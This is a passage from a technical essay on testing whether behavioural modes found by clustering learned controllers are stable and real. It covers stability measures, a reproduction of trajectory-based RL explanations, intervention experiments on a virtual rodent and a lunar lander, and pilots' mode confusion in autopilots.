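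Scoring each mode separately would catch this. One measure that Masoero and colleagues review matches each mode from the first analysis with the most similar mode in the second, then divides the number of steps in both modes by the number in either. The recovery mode scores 40/520 = 0.08, while the walking modes score 1 and 0.92. Some other measures in their review depend only on whether a mode's members stay together. Those would give the lost recovery mode a perfect score, because all 40 of its steps moved to the same mode.

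### Matching the labels

To follow individual modes from one analysis to the next, the analyst has to match their labels, which are arbitrary. Analysts usually choose the pairing of labels that leaves the fewest steps in disagreement. In the table above there are only two pairings, which leave 15 and 85 steps in disagreement. With ten modes there are over 3.6 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all.

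Giving each new cluster the label of the nearest old cluster centre can produce a poor match when the labels are assigned one at a time. Suppose the old centres are at 0 and 10 and the new ones are at 4 and 0. If the analyst starts with the new centre at 4, it takes the label of the old centre at 0. The new centre at 0 must then take the label of the old centre at 10, although swapping the labels would fit far better. Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026) use a greedy matching rule of this kind in *ERICA* and show cases where it goes wrong. They object that choosing the best pairing gives too optimistic a picture. That is a fair objection to raw agreement, but it doesn't apply to the ARI, which uses no pairing.

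### Why a stable clustering can be wrong

One way to choose the number of modes is to pick the number that gives the most stable result. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) analysed this idea mathematically in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They called an algorithm stable if, on average, it gives nearly the same clustering for two independent samples from the same source. They then studied what happens as the samples grow, for algorithms that always find the best value of some objective, such as the sum of squares in k-means.

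If the source has a single best clustering, such an algorithm becomes perfectly stable with enough data. If a symmetry makes several clusterings equally good, it stays unstable, because the one it returns depends on the random sample. Both results hold whether or not the number of clusters is right.

The 60 rows used earlier to compare algorithms, in groups of 40, 10 and 10, illustrate this. The best k-means solution with two clusters merges the two small groups, but it fits only slightly better than the next-best solution. If an analyst draws 60 rows at random from these, with repeats allowed, a different solution fits best about a quarter of the time. With 6,000 rows in the same proportions, that would almost never happen, so the two-cluster answer would be stable even though the data still contain three groups.

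The same reasoning applies to a smooth gait. If the gait were a perfectly even loop, an analyst could cut it into equal arcs starting anywhere, so the cuts would differ from sample to sample. But real gaits are never perfectly even, and with enough recordings the analysis will usually produce the same cuts each time. Slices of a continuous movement can therefore be very stable.

In practice, k-means often misses the best solution, which makes instability somewhat more informative. If there are three tight groups and four centres, the spare centre may split any of the groups, depending on where the algorithm starts. Von Luxburg's 2010 review of the theory explains that instability between restarts can therefore reveal that there are too many clusters. Instability is less useful for detecting too few.

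Sorooshyari and colleagues, who call stability necessary but not sufficient, ran into this problem with a dataset they made of 100 points from four overlapping groups, with 1,000 measurements per point. Their stability score favoured two clusters for k-means, at 0.992 out of a possible 1, so that score alone could not have revealed the mistake. Ward's method and single linkage, which merges clusters according to their closest members, both gave four clusters with almost the same stability (0.995 and 0.998).

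Coarse groupings tend to be more stable, because the widest gaps are the easiest to find again. For a running robot, "in the air" and "on the ground" would probably be more stable than any finer division, but an operator may need the finer one. Stability scores are more useful when they have a clear peak. On benchmark data with well-separated groups, Masoero and colleagues found that the scores were highest at the true number of groups, as long as the algorithm suited their shape. The scores were flatter where the number was less obvious.

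### Restarting and resampling

A recent paper on language models shows how little a restart test covers. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) took 1,625 problems that several versions of one family of language models had got wrong. They computed three measurements from the token probabilities in the failed attempts and used k-means to sort the problems into four regimes. Their main analysis started the four centres at positions set in advance by rules. To check that this choice had not produced the regimes, they reran k-means from 50 random starts, matched the labels with the Hungarian algorithm, and used each result to classify 251 failures from a model outside the family.

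In 42 of the 50 restarts, the outside model's failures fell mainly in the same regime as in the main analysis. Islah and colleagues take this as evidence that their conclusion is robust, and it is decent evidence for that one conclusion. But in the other eight restarts, the answer changed even though the data, features and number of clusters were the same. It would help to know whether those eight also had a higher sum of squares, since an analyst who keeps the best of many restarts would then discard them.

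Applying the four regimes to an outside model is a much weaker test than one across training runs. K-means will sort any model's failures into them, whether or not they fit. A stronger test would cluster the outside model's failures separately and check whether similar regimes emerge.

ERICA, the tool by Sorooshyari and colleagues, tests the sample of data. It works with any clustering algorithm that can assign new rows to its clusters:

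1. Cluster all the data, as a reference.
2. Cluster a random 80% of it, and assign each row in the remaining 20% to one of the new clusters.
3. Match the new clusters to the reference ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 200), recording where each left-out row goes.
5. For each row, find the share of its assignments that went to its most common cluster. Average these shares within each cluster, then average over the clusters.

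In 200 rounds, each row is left out about 40 times. If it goes to cluster A 30 times and to cluster B 10 times, its share is 0.75. Sorooshyari and colleagues give 1/*K* as the score for *K* clusters when there is no structure, but the practical baseline is a little higher. If a row goes to one of four clusters at random 40 times, its most common cluster will typically receive about 13 of the assignments, a share of 0.33 rather than 0.25. On one breast cancer dataset, k-means with four clusters scored only 0.385 for the least stable cluster, barely above chance, and 0.493 for the most stable.

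For a learned controller, step 2 should leave out whole runs. A mode that appears in only a few runs will then look unstable, though it may still be real. If 3 of 100 runs contain an emergency stop, about one subsample in ten will include at most one of those three runs. Recording more emergency stops would remedy this.

### A reproduction in five environments

The most thorough published attempt to repeat an analysis of this kind is a reproduction by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. The original work, by Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), explains a controller's decisions by tracing them to groups of the runs that it learned from. The method has four steps:

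1. Compress each run into a vector with a neural network.
2. Cluster the vectors with XMeans, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. For each cluster, train a new controller on all the runs except those in the cluster.
4. For a given decision, find a cluster whose removal changes the action, and attribute the decision to it.

Deshmukh and colleagues reported that the clusters had clear meanings. The reproduction tested this in the three original environments and two new ones, with mixed results:

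| Environment | Meanings recovered |
|---|---|
| Grid world | All three |
| Seaquest | One of three |
| HalfCheetah | None |
| Breakout | None, but the team stopped the experiments early |
| Q*Bert | None, but the team stopped the experiments early |

In the grid world, an agent must cross a board of 49 squares to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The three meanings were reaching the goal in the top right corner, reaching it from the middle of the board, and falling into the lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted a meaning as recovered if more than 90% of the runs in at least one cluster matched it. They recovered all three with the original 60 runs and again with 250.

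They also found a fourth pattern, in which all the runs in a cluster had the same length, but it disappeared when they used 250 runs. Without the larger sample, they could easily have reported that the clusters represent run length.

The 90% rule also needs a comparison with chance. Suppose 80% of all runs have some trait, and an analyst splits 60 runs at random into ten groups of six. Each group has about a one in four chance of containing only runs with the trait, so at least one of the ten will almost certainly pass the rule. The meanings in the grid world, particularly falling into the lava, are more specific than a trait this common, but counting how often random groups pass the rule would have shown whether chance could explain them.

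In Seaquest, the team cut 717 runs into about 24,000 short pieces and looked for three behaviours: refilling oxygen, exploding and fighting at the surface. They detected these from the screen, for example by checking whether the oxygen bar grew. Only refilling oxygen was strongly linked to one cluster. Two of that cluster's five example frames showed the submarine at the surface, but the other three seemed to come from shortly before the game reset. Two clusters were somewhat associated with explosions, but the behaviours overlapped too much to label the clusters with confidence.

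The team found the HalfCheetah recordings too complex to interpret. They also tried removing clusters from the training data. In the grid world, the controller trained on all the runs had the highest expected score, as Deshmukh and colleagues had claimed, but for HalfCheetah, removing a cluster raised the expected score in seven cases out of ten.

These failures are hard to attribute to any one cause. The team had the original code only for the grid world, so they wrote the rest themselves and guessed many of the settings. They also used a newer version of Seaquest, trained their controllers only briefly, and may have combined the network's outputs differently. With so many differences, the results don't show whether the original clusters were accidents of one dataset or the new analysis missed them. Still, the published description was not enough for another team to find the same groups.

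Even the original grid-world code did not always give the same clusters, because it did not set its random seeds properly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that reproducing one of the original figures may take more than one attempt. Stopping at the first match selects the result, so it would be better to report how many attempts matched.

### XMeans, DBSCAN and 20 people

The reproduction also replaced XMeans with DBSCAN in the grid world. DBSCAN found eight clusters instead of ten, with less overlap on the map, and the same three meanings remained. This is better evidence of stability than another restart, because DBSCAN groups points by density and XMeans by distance to a centre. But the comparison relied on pictures and the three meanings. Two clusterings could both contain a lava group and still disagree about most of the other runs. An ARI between the two sets of labels would have measured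 that disagreement.

The choice of algorithm affected some explanations. On a larger board, DBSCAN produced clusters of very different sizes, so it traced some decisions to just one or two runs that passed through the square in question. With XMeans, every explanation included runs that never went there.

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people whether the explanations made sense, and the reproduction repeated this with 20. For each of two squares on the board, participants saw the controller's action and four runs. Two of the runs came from the cluster to which the method attributed the action, one came from a different cluster, and one was chosen at random from all the runs. Participants first picked the single run that best explained the action, then every run they thought explained it.

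About 72.5% of the first answers named one of the two runs from the responsible cluster, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second question, participants identified both runs about 63% of the time, compared with one time in six for someone who knew there were two and guessed. These results were similar to the original ones, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew no conclusion from them because the sample was so small.

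That seems right, and the number of people is only part of the problem. Asking 20 people about two squares gives 40 answers, which is probably enough to rule out pure guessing on those squares. But those two decisions may have been easy, so the answers provide very little evidence about the other squares. Asking the same 20 people about 20 decisions would have improved the study more than asking another 20 people about the same two. Most participants had also studied mathematics, computer science or engineering, so they may not represent other users.

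### When methods disagree

Changing the method can alter even the number of groups. Sorooshyari and colleagues applied three algorithms to three breast cancer datasets, each with measurements of 22,283 genes, and used their stability score to choose the number of clusters:

| Dataset | k-means | Ward's method | Single linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Transbig | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| VDX | 5 | 2 | 6 |

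Medical researchers generally recognise four molecular subtypes of breast cancer, but none of the nine results has four clusters. An analyst who had used only one algorithm on one dataset would not have seen this. The number of clusters is also uncertain for the simulated robots of Yasui and colleagues, whose method found about 7 to 17 for Walker2D.

Researchers who study animal behaviour have a closely related problem, which is to divide movement tracked from points on an animal's body in video into natural units without labels. B-SOiD reduces the dimensionality of pose features with UMAP and clusters the result by density. VAME trains a recurrent network to compress short windows of movement and then groups the compressed windows. Keypoint-MoSeq uses a sticky prior to fit a switching model in which each unit has its own dynamics.

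*Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb et al., 2024) compared its method with B-SOiD, VAME and other alternatives. The method's boundaries corresponded better to sudden changes in movement, and its units were more closely related to brain activity and to human labels. One reason is that tracked points jitter from frame to frame, and a clustering algorithm can label the jitter as a change of behaviour. The same could happen with a controller whose motor commands jitter.

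The comparison is useful because it tests the methods against evidence that none of them used, such as brain recordings. For a controller, that evidence could be anything left out of the clustering, such as whether the next 50 steps end in a fall. But the developers of the winning method made the comparison, and a method that wins on average may still divide a particular recording badly. Users also tune Keypoint-MoSeq's stickiness to get units of a chosen typical length, often around 0.4 seconds, so the typical length is not a discovery about the animal.

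Two methods can disagree about a controller and both be accurate. K-means on states may well divide a run by posture, while a switching model divides the same run by dynamics. Modes that appear with both methods deserve more trust, and the analyst should report the others together with the method that found them. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common. Ward's method and k-means minimise the same sum of squares, so they make many of the same mistakes.

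### Retraining the controller

Training the controller again from a different seed is the strongest of the five tests, but the comparison needs care, because the neurons of two networks do not correspond. Unit 12 may respond to tilt in one network, while in the other it is unit 40 that does so, or no single unit at all. A cluster centre from one network's hidden activations is therefore meaningless in the other. What the two networks can share is the situations they face, so the analyst should compare labels there:

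1. Collect states from both controllers' runs, for example 2,500 from each, so that neither controller supplies all the situations.
2. Feed all 5,000 states to both networks and record each one's hidden activations.
3. Cluster each network's activations separately, with the same method and settings.
4. Compute the ARI between the two sets of labels for the 5,000 states.

Recurrent controllers need to be compared on sequences of observations rather than single states, with both networks receiving the same sequences. The longer a sequence is, the less it resembles what the network that did not produce it would encounter, since that network's own actions would have led to different observations. Short sequences are therefore safer, as long as they extend further back than the past observations that matter to the controller's behaviour.

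The two versions of the one-line Mountain Car rule, one pushing left first and the other right, show why it matters to compare controllers in the same situations. Their recorded runs look different, and clustering the runs might give different modes. But the two versions choose the same action in every state except when the car is at rest, so comparing their actions on the same states would correctly find almost no difference.

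States and actions, unlike neurons, mean the same thing for both controllers, so the analyst can also apply one controller's clusters directly to the other. Masoero and colleagues designed a test for medical studies that does this with datasets. They cluster one dataset, use the result to label a second, and compare those labels with a fresh clustering of the second. The same test on controllers would show whether the first controller's modes match those an analyst would have found in the second.

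Their version for individual clusters would be especially useful. In one simulation, two datasets each had three groups but shared only two. The first dataset's unshared group scored about zero. One of the shared groups also scored lower, because the second dataset's new group was close to it and the clusters from the first dataset did not separate them. For controllers, scores like these could distinguish a mode that two controllers share from one that only the first has, and could flag where the second has developed new behaviour.

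No published study appears to have tested whether the same modes return in robot, vehicle or game controllers trained from different seeds. Omidshafiei and colleagues came closest by comparing two training runs, but they did not test a list of modes.

The best available evidence comes from neuroscience. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. Each network learns a vector of weights for every recorded neuron, and clustering these vectors might reveal types of neuron. Every network describes the same neurons, so the cluster labels can be compared directly across networks.

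Nellen and colleagues first clustered one network's vectors three times, changing only the clustering's starting point. The results already agreed poorly when they asked for many clusters. They then trained three networks from different seeds and clustered each one from the same starting point, and the results agreed even less. Repeating the clustering on one network would therefore have overestimated how consistently the same groups appear after retraining. The same is probably true of controllers, although they learn by acting and may vary more or less than networks trained on a fixed set of recordings.

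Nellen and colleagues also added a penalty during training that pulls the vectors into clusters. This roughly doubled the ARI between networks, but beyond a certain strength the networks' predictions got worse and the ARI stopped improving. The ARI had no clear peak between 5 and 60 clusters at any setting. They conclude that these neurons probably form a continuum without distinct types.

The lack of a peak would be weak evidence alone, but the team also applied the method to cells from a marmoset's retina, where biologists already recognise distinct types. The ARI between retrained networks there was 0.96. This positive control makes the result for the mouse cortex much more convincing. A study of controllers could include some with planted modes for the same purpose.

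The result across training seeds also needs to be compared with the results of the weaker tests. Suppose five controllers trained from different seeds have an average pairwise ARI of 0.5. If restarting and resampling within each controller gives 0.9, most of the disagreement between controllers comes from training. If it gives only 0.5, the analysis is too unstable to show whether the controllers differ.

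A controller's modes can be real even if controllers trained from other seeds have different ones. If that controller is the one in use, its own modes are the ones that matter, but retraining it makes the old list unreliable. Strong agreement between seeds can also be misleading, because the controllers share a body and a task. Any controller that makes HalfCheetah run has to land after each stride, so a landing mode could appear with every seed even if none of the networks handles landing separately.

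## Testing whether the controller itself uses the modes

A stable cluster may come from the body, the task or the terrain rather than the controller. The analyst can test whether the controller itself uses the cluster as a separate mode by putting a different controller in the same body or by changing the activity inside the original controller's network.

### Another controller in the same body

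In a substitution test, the analyst runs a second controller with a known structure in the same body and on the same task, then repeats the analysis with the same settings. If the same phases appear, the body and the task are enough to produce them.

Something close to the sine-wave negative control already exists for HalfCheetah. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made five simulated robots move forward using simple oscillators. Each joint aims for the position

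*a* sin(*θ* + *φ*) + *b*,

where *a*, *φ* and *b* are the joint's amplitude, phase shift and offset. The angle *θ* advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. A simple feedback rule at each joint turns these targets into torques. The whole controller has about a dozen adjustable numbers, and tuning them for HalfCheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor. Across the five robots, the oscillators performed about as well as networks trained with one standard algorithm (PPO), though not as well as those trained with SAC.

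The oscillators' targets don't depend on the robot's state, so they can't respond to a landing or to the body's height. If clustering the oscillators' runs gave the same six-phase cycle that Yasui and colleagues found, the cycle would not be evidence of anything in the trained network. The branch at cluster 5 would be an even better test. Yasui's team think the network switches between the shorter and longer cycles according to pitching speed, which an oscillator can't do. However, a body driven at a steady rhythm can still alternate between different kinds of bounce, as a ball on a vibrating plate does. If the oscillators' runs also branched, the branch would not require the controller to select a cycle.

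Each oscillator contains a small switch because *θ* has two speeds, so the analyst should also try equal speeds. Another useful substitute is a linear policy, which multiplies the state by one fixed table of weights. It responds to sensors but applies the same rule in every state, at least until a motor reaches its limit.

Even if the phases reappear, the original network may treat them separately. Raffin and colleagues' results include a similar case. Their oscillators made the robots run without sensing their overall posture, but networks trained with SAC got much worse when the researchers added noise to a single sensor. Networks trained with that noise learned to ignore the sensor. Two controllers can therefore do the same job in the same body even though only one depends on a particular input. If the phases don't reappear, the substitute may just be running at a different speed, so the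 comparison should match speeds where possible.

A substitute controller sometimes behaves very differently. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, built a controller for a simulated rat from the known wiring of the mammalian spinal cord. As its target speed rose, the rat went from standing to walking, trotting and bounding. Ordinary networks with the same body and rewards kept stepping at a target speed of zero, and their footfalls were irregular, with no distinct changes of gait. The body alone therefore doesn't produce the gaits. But the team trained each kind of ordinary network only once per type of actuator. They also fixed the spinal controller's rhythm circuit in advance, so its gaits come largely from the design.

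*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) also compared controllers in the same rat body. A controller that had first learned to imitate real rats walked, trotted and galloped much like them, while one trained from scratch reached the same speeds with unnatural movements. The recordings used for imitation contained no trotting or galloping, so the demands of moving faster must have helped produce those gaits. However, each target speed had a separately trained policy, so the experiment doesn't show one policy switching between gaits.

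### Did the running robot's network acquire phases?

Yasui and colleagues conclude from clustering states that the policy "internally acquires a quasi-periodic phase structure", but elsewhere they say only that it is "presumed" to have acquired such a structure.

Their reading is reasonable. Training changed only the network, and an untrained network would not have produced such a regular run, so something the network learned makes the phases occur. A network without memory also needs no internal clock, because it can get its place in the stride from the robot's posture, so it is sensible to look for the phases in the states. The fitted models also suggest that the network relies on different inputs in different phases, such as the body's height when the robot is in the air.

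The main objection is that Yasui and colleagues did not analyse the outputs of the network's two inner layers of 256 units. The argument from training would also apply to the oscillators, since tuning a dozen numbers turns a motionless body into a running one without creating any rule for landing. Behaviour alone also cannot show whether the controller uses the modes, because differently built networks can produce the same control actions. *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (2026) constructed several such networks.

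The differences between inputs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the controller always adds 0.2 times the pitching speed to a torque. If pitching speed typically varies by 1 radian per second in one phase and by 4 in another, it contributes about 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Yasui and colleagues measured importance by the average size of such contributions, so pitching speed would look four times as important in the second phase, even though the controller uses the same rule in both. This could also explain why pitching speed stood out in the rows that led to the longer cycle.

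The clusters are good evidence that the robot's motion has phases, but calling those phases internal to the policy is premature without a substitution test or some measurement of the network.

### Why recording the network isn't enough

Recording the inner layers would help, but units can track a mode without influencing it. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* describes an artificial network of 100 units that stores two binary values and so has four discrete states. The researchers added another 100 units, of which roughly 20 responded to the stored values but played no part in setting them. Clustering these units could recover the states, but in the paper's example, stimulating them for 100 milliseconds was ineffective, while a single 5-millisecond pulse to the original units was effective.

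An intervention test changes activity inside the network and checks whether the behaviour changes as the proposed mode predicts. If a group of units produces a particular mode, silencing those units should remove that mode and leave the other modes mostly intact. Silencing the same number of other units should have less effect.

Gradually changing the controller's activity can show whether two modes are separate or lie on a continuum. Bhattasali and colleagues did this at a speed where their rat normally trots, by turning down two cell types that keep the left and right legs alternating. The rat kept trotting until these cells' activity fell to about 35% of normal, and it was bounding by the time their activity reached about 10%. Completely silencing two other cell types left the trot intact, which is a useful control.

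The sudden change suggests two distinct gaits, but the method of classifying strides may exaggerate it. The left and right legs land half a cycle apart in an ideal trot and together in an ideal bound. Bhattasali and colleagues assigned a stride to a gait if its timing was within a quarter of a cycle of the ideal, so the label would switch at the midpoint even if the timing changed smoothly. A plot of the time between the left and right footfalls would show whether the timing itself changes suddenly.

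### The virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, a preprint, used intervention tests on a learned controller with many behaviours. They trained a single recurrent network to control a simulated rat in four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps
- collecting orbs in a maze
- climbing out of a hilly bowl
- touching a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds

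The network received camera images and readings from the body, but no signal indicating its current task. To find the rat's behaviours, Merel and colleagues described its posture and movement at each moment with 60 features and made a t-SNE map from these. They used an algorithm to divide the map into clusters, then labelled the clusters by hand. The behaviours included running, jumping, climbing, spinning and rearing (standing on hind legs).

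The network has a core, which combines sensory information, and one to three policy layers, which produce actions. Activity in the core typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds and differed clearly between tasks. Activity in the policy layers changed within a second and was more similar across tasks when the rat was doing the same thing. This suggests that the core represents the context and the policy layers produce the movements. The training method encouraged this division, because the core learned only from predicting future reward and the training signal for actions did not reach it.

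Merel and colleagues then intervened in the double-touch task, using two agents trained from different seeds. These agents reliably reached the ball with rears and spinning jumps. The researchers ranked units by how much their activity changed during these behaviours, then held groups of units at their average values. Holding 64 of the 128 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. When they held core units instead, the rat could still do the jump but sometimes missed the ball.

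This is causal evidence that the two parts of the network have different roles. It is weaker evidence that the spinning jump is a separate mode, because silencing half of the layer closest to the motors could disrupt almost any difficult movement. Merel and colleagues don't report silencing 64 random units for comparison, or checking whether the rat could still run with the chosen 64 silenced. Holding units at their average values can also put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. For example, if one unit is at 1 whenever another is at 0, and vice versa, the two are never both at 0.5.

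The researchers also tried to trigger behaviours by overwriting units' memory with the average sequence of activity recorded during a behaviour. Replaying the activity from a spin during the double-touch task sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture and what it was already doing. This worked more reliably in layers closer to the motors. Stimulating the core rarely caused spins but occasionally caused dashes.

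Replaying activity in the last layer is close to replaying the motor commands themselves, so a spin would be likely even if the network had no spinning mode. Replaying only the first tenth of a second and then letting the network run freely would be more informative. If the rat completed the spin, the network would be sustaining the behaviour by itself, much as the four-state network keeps its new state after a brief pulse. The dependence on posture fits a controller that continuously combines its memory with the state of the body at least as well as it fits one with a simple switch.

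The patterns of activity don't settle the matter either. During the double touch, units in both the core and the policy layers peaked one after another, evenly covering the time between touches. Merel and colleagues also found that the network's overall activity moved in different loops for running and for the double touch. Separate loops could be separate modes, but each loop is a continuous movement with no natural boundaries. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) found similar rotations in networks that controlled reaching, so such rotations can occur with only one kind of movement. Both papers also used a method that looks specifically for rotations.

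### Later work on the rodent

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained networks to make the simulated body imitate real rats. The networks' activity predicted neural activity in two movement-related areas of the rats' brains better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. A later correction (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025, *Author Correction*) increased the reported number of neurons from 2,092 to 3,831 but left the conclusions unchanged.

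The team also trained networks to control bodies with between half and twice the normal mass. Many of these networks were worse at imitating the rats and predicting the activity of the neurons. The activity inside a controller therefore depends partly on the body it learned to control, so even clusters of hidden activations partly reflect that body.

Another experiment perturbed the random variability inside the network. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review, describes the result as support for the minimal intervention principle, under which a controller should correct only the errors that matter for its goal. That principle doesn't require discrete modes, and the experiment was not an attempt to switch a behaviour on or off.

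The 2026 rodent controller in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* has an explicit mode variable, a gate that selects one of two parts at each step. One part tends to continue the current behaviour, which suits precise control, and the other moves more freely between behaviours, which suits exploration. The gate has separate thresholds for switching on and off, so small fluctuations don't flip it back and forth. A version without the exploring part failed to find distant food. This is good evidence that the controller uses both modes, but its designers built them in. An analyst could use it as a positive control by hiding the gate's value and checking whether a discovery method recovers it.

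### Steering a lunar lander between modes

Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, tried to switch modes in policies that land a simulated spacecraft. They chose two policies that usually did well but sometimes failed badly, and proceeded as follows:

1. Record the activations of the last hidden layer and map them with PaCMAP.
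2. Find a failed landing and a successful one whose activations start close together.
3. Choose a target from later in the successful landing, where the policy seems to be in the desired mode.
4. Starting from the failed landing, use an approximate model of the lander's physics to plan a sequence of actions that brings the activations as close as possible to the target.
5. Apply those actions to the lander and observe the result.

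They repeated the procedure in reverse, steering successful landings towards the activations of failed ones. A score of 200 counts as solving the task.

| Policy | Direction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crash to landing | −115 | 241 |
| A | Landing to crash | 245 | −116 |
| B | Endless hovering to landing | −58 | 228 |
| B | Landing to endless hovering | 233 | −79 |

The method worked in both directions, which is better evidence than a rescue alone. But these policies have no memory, so their activations depend only on the spacecraft's current position, speed and tilt, and the planned actions could change them only by moving the spacecraft. In its original run, policy A never fired the main engine and fell straight down. The planned actions fired that engine to slow the fall and used the side engine to correct the tilt. Any competent pilot would probably have done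 the same, and the policy may have landed safely because it was now in an easier situation.

The results show that the outcome depends on which region the lander reaches, but they do not show that the regions are distinct modes inside the network. A policy with one smooth rule could also land from some states and crash from others. A fair comparison would need a second planned sequence that aims for the position, speed and tilt of the successful landing and ignores the activations. The activations would have helped to identify which physical differences matter to the policy only if this second sequence worked less well. Remman and colleagues also tested only two chosen situations, after removing the random engine noise and the random push at the start of each episode.

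A more direct test would leave the spacecraft where it is and change the activations. Copying a whole layer's activations from the successful landing would be uninformative, because all later layers and the action would then match that landing. Gradual changes to the last hidden layer wouldn't reveal a threshold either, because the action, before any squashing, is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. If the action is −0.8 at the centre of one cluster and 0.6 at the centre of the other, it must be −0.1 halfway between them.

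A better test would change only the part of an earlier layer's activations that distinguishes the clusters. The analyst can then vary the tilt and speed slightly and check whether the policy responds as it normally does in the other mode. A network without memory recomputes its activations at every step, so the analyst has to reapply the change each time.

### Predicting the next action

A prediction test needs only recorded runs. The analyst fits one model that predicts the next action from the current state, and another that also receives the current mode. The mode is useful for predicting actions if the second model does better on unseen runs.

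For a deterministic controller without memory, such as the HalfCheetah network, the mode can't in principle add any information about the action, because the state already determines it. If the policy adds fresh random noise at every step, a mode inferred from earlier steps can't predict that noise either.

The mode label must come only from steps before the current action. The labels in the follow-up by Yasui and colleagues fail this requirement because the clustered rows include that action. A hidden Markov model also fails it if it labels each step using the whole run. For this test, the model should use only the forward pass, up to the step before the action.

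With a recurrent controller, the mode may improve predictions by reflecting the network's memory. Because that memory depends on past sensor inputs, the comparison should include a model that is given recent history. If that model predicts as well without the mode, the mode is only a summary of the history.

A mode can help a simpler model predict the action even when the state completely determines it. Suppose a steering error *s* is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The controller does nothing when *s* is negative and applies a correction of 2*s* when *s* is positive. The table shows how much of the variance in the correction different models explain.

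| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One straight line | 80% |
| Two straight lines, divided at *s* = 0.5 | 94% |
| Two straight lines, divided at *s* = 0, where the rule changes | 100% |
| A flexible model without modes | 100% |

The correct modes make the straight-line model perfect, but even a badly placed division gives most of the improvement. Comparing against arbitrary divisions is therefore as important here as it is for the models fitted to HalfCheetah's clusters. The flexible model gains nothing from the modes, because it can learn the bend in the rule from the state alone.

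People are limited in much the same way as the straight-line model. Nobody can read HalfCheetah's 17 state variables and work out six torques 20 times a second, but a person might remember a simple rule for each of a few modes. People also often lack part of the state. Someone who sees only the car's position in Mountain Car can't tell whether the one-line rule is pushing it left or right. The label "moving right" supplies the missing direction, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a separate mode.

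## Comparing discovered modes with those operators perceive

A label like "moving right" helps a person predict what the car will do only if that person can tell when the label applies. Similarly, a discovered mode shown on a display or taught in a training manual helps operators only if they can recognise it while the machine is running and it gives them the right idea of what comes next. A mode can pass every test of stability without meeting these requirements, so the analyst also needs to measure which modes operators perceive.

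### Asking operators which mode the machine is in

The most direct way to measure which modes operators perceive is to ask them what mode the machine is in and what it will change to next. Sarter and Woods did this with their twenty airline pilots during a realistic simulated flight designed to include rare events. The pilots flew a Boeing 737 trainer for an hour from Los Angeles towards San Francisco, and the researchers questioned them during quiet moments without stopping the simulation.

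Few pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but many made mistakes in rare situations. When asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which sets engine power. At that speed, it would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back. Thirteen pilots did not understand what the autothrottle does during takeoff, and another three understood but still gave the wrong procedure. Operators can therefore describe a mode correctly and still misuse it, which is a good reason to question them during operation rather than on a form afterwards.

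The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The main cue was that some symbols had disappeared, and people are bad at noticing when something is missing.

Researchers can check an operator's answer against an autopilot's recorded mode, but a learned controller has no recorded mode, so the analyst can only check the answer against what the machine does next. If an operator says that a robot is about to slow down, the analyst can check whether it does so within five seconds. The score needs a baseline, because if the robot slows down after 30% of randomly timed pauses in the test, an operator who always predicted a slowdown would be right 30% of the time.

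### Comparing the machine with a mental model

An analyst can also write down what operators probably believe about the machine and compare it with the machine's actual behaviour. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both as finite-state machines. A program then checks every possible sequence of events and reports any that make the two differ.

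His example comes from a NASA simulator study with airline crews. A captain flying an MD-88 had to climb from 2,100 feet and level off at 5,000. Setting 5,000 in the altitude window armed the altitude capture, which tells the autopilot to level off there. Soon after passing 4,000 feet, the aircraft was close enough to start levelling off, so the autopilot entered a separate altitude capture mode and disarmed the setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to climb faster. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, but altitude capture was no longer armed to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and levelled off at about 5,500.

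Rushby reduced the pilot's mental model to a single belief, that the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. The pilot forms this belief when arming the capture and holds it until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot disarms the capture.

| Event | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture armed | Will level off | Pilot expects it to level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
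| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The mental model leaves out the altitude capture mode, but this causes no disagreement until the last event. The program found the sequence in 0.24 seconds. When Rushby tried a repair that other researchers had proposed, the program found a new disagreement, and fixing that one exposed a third. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no more disagreements.

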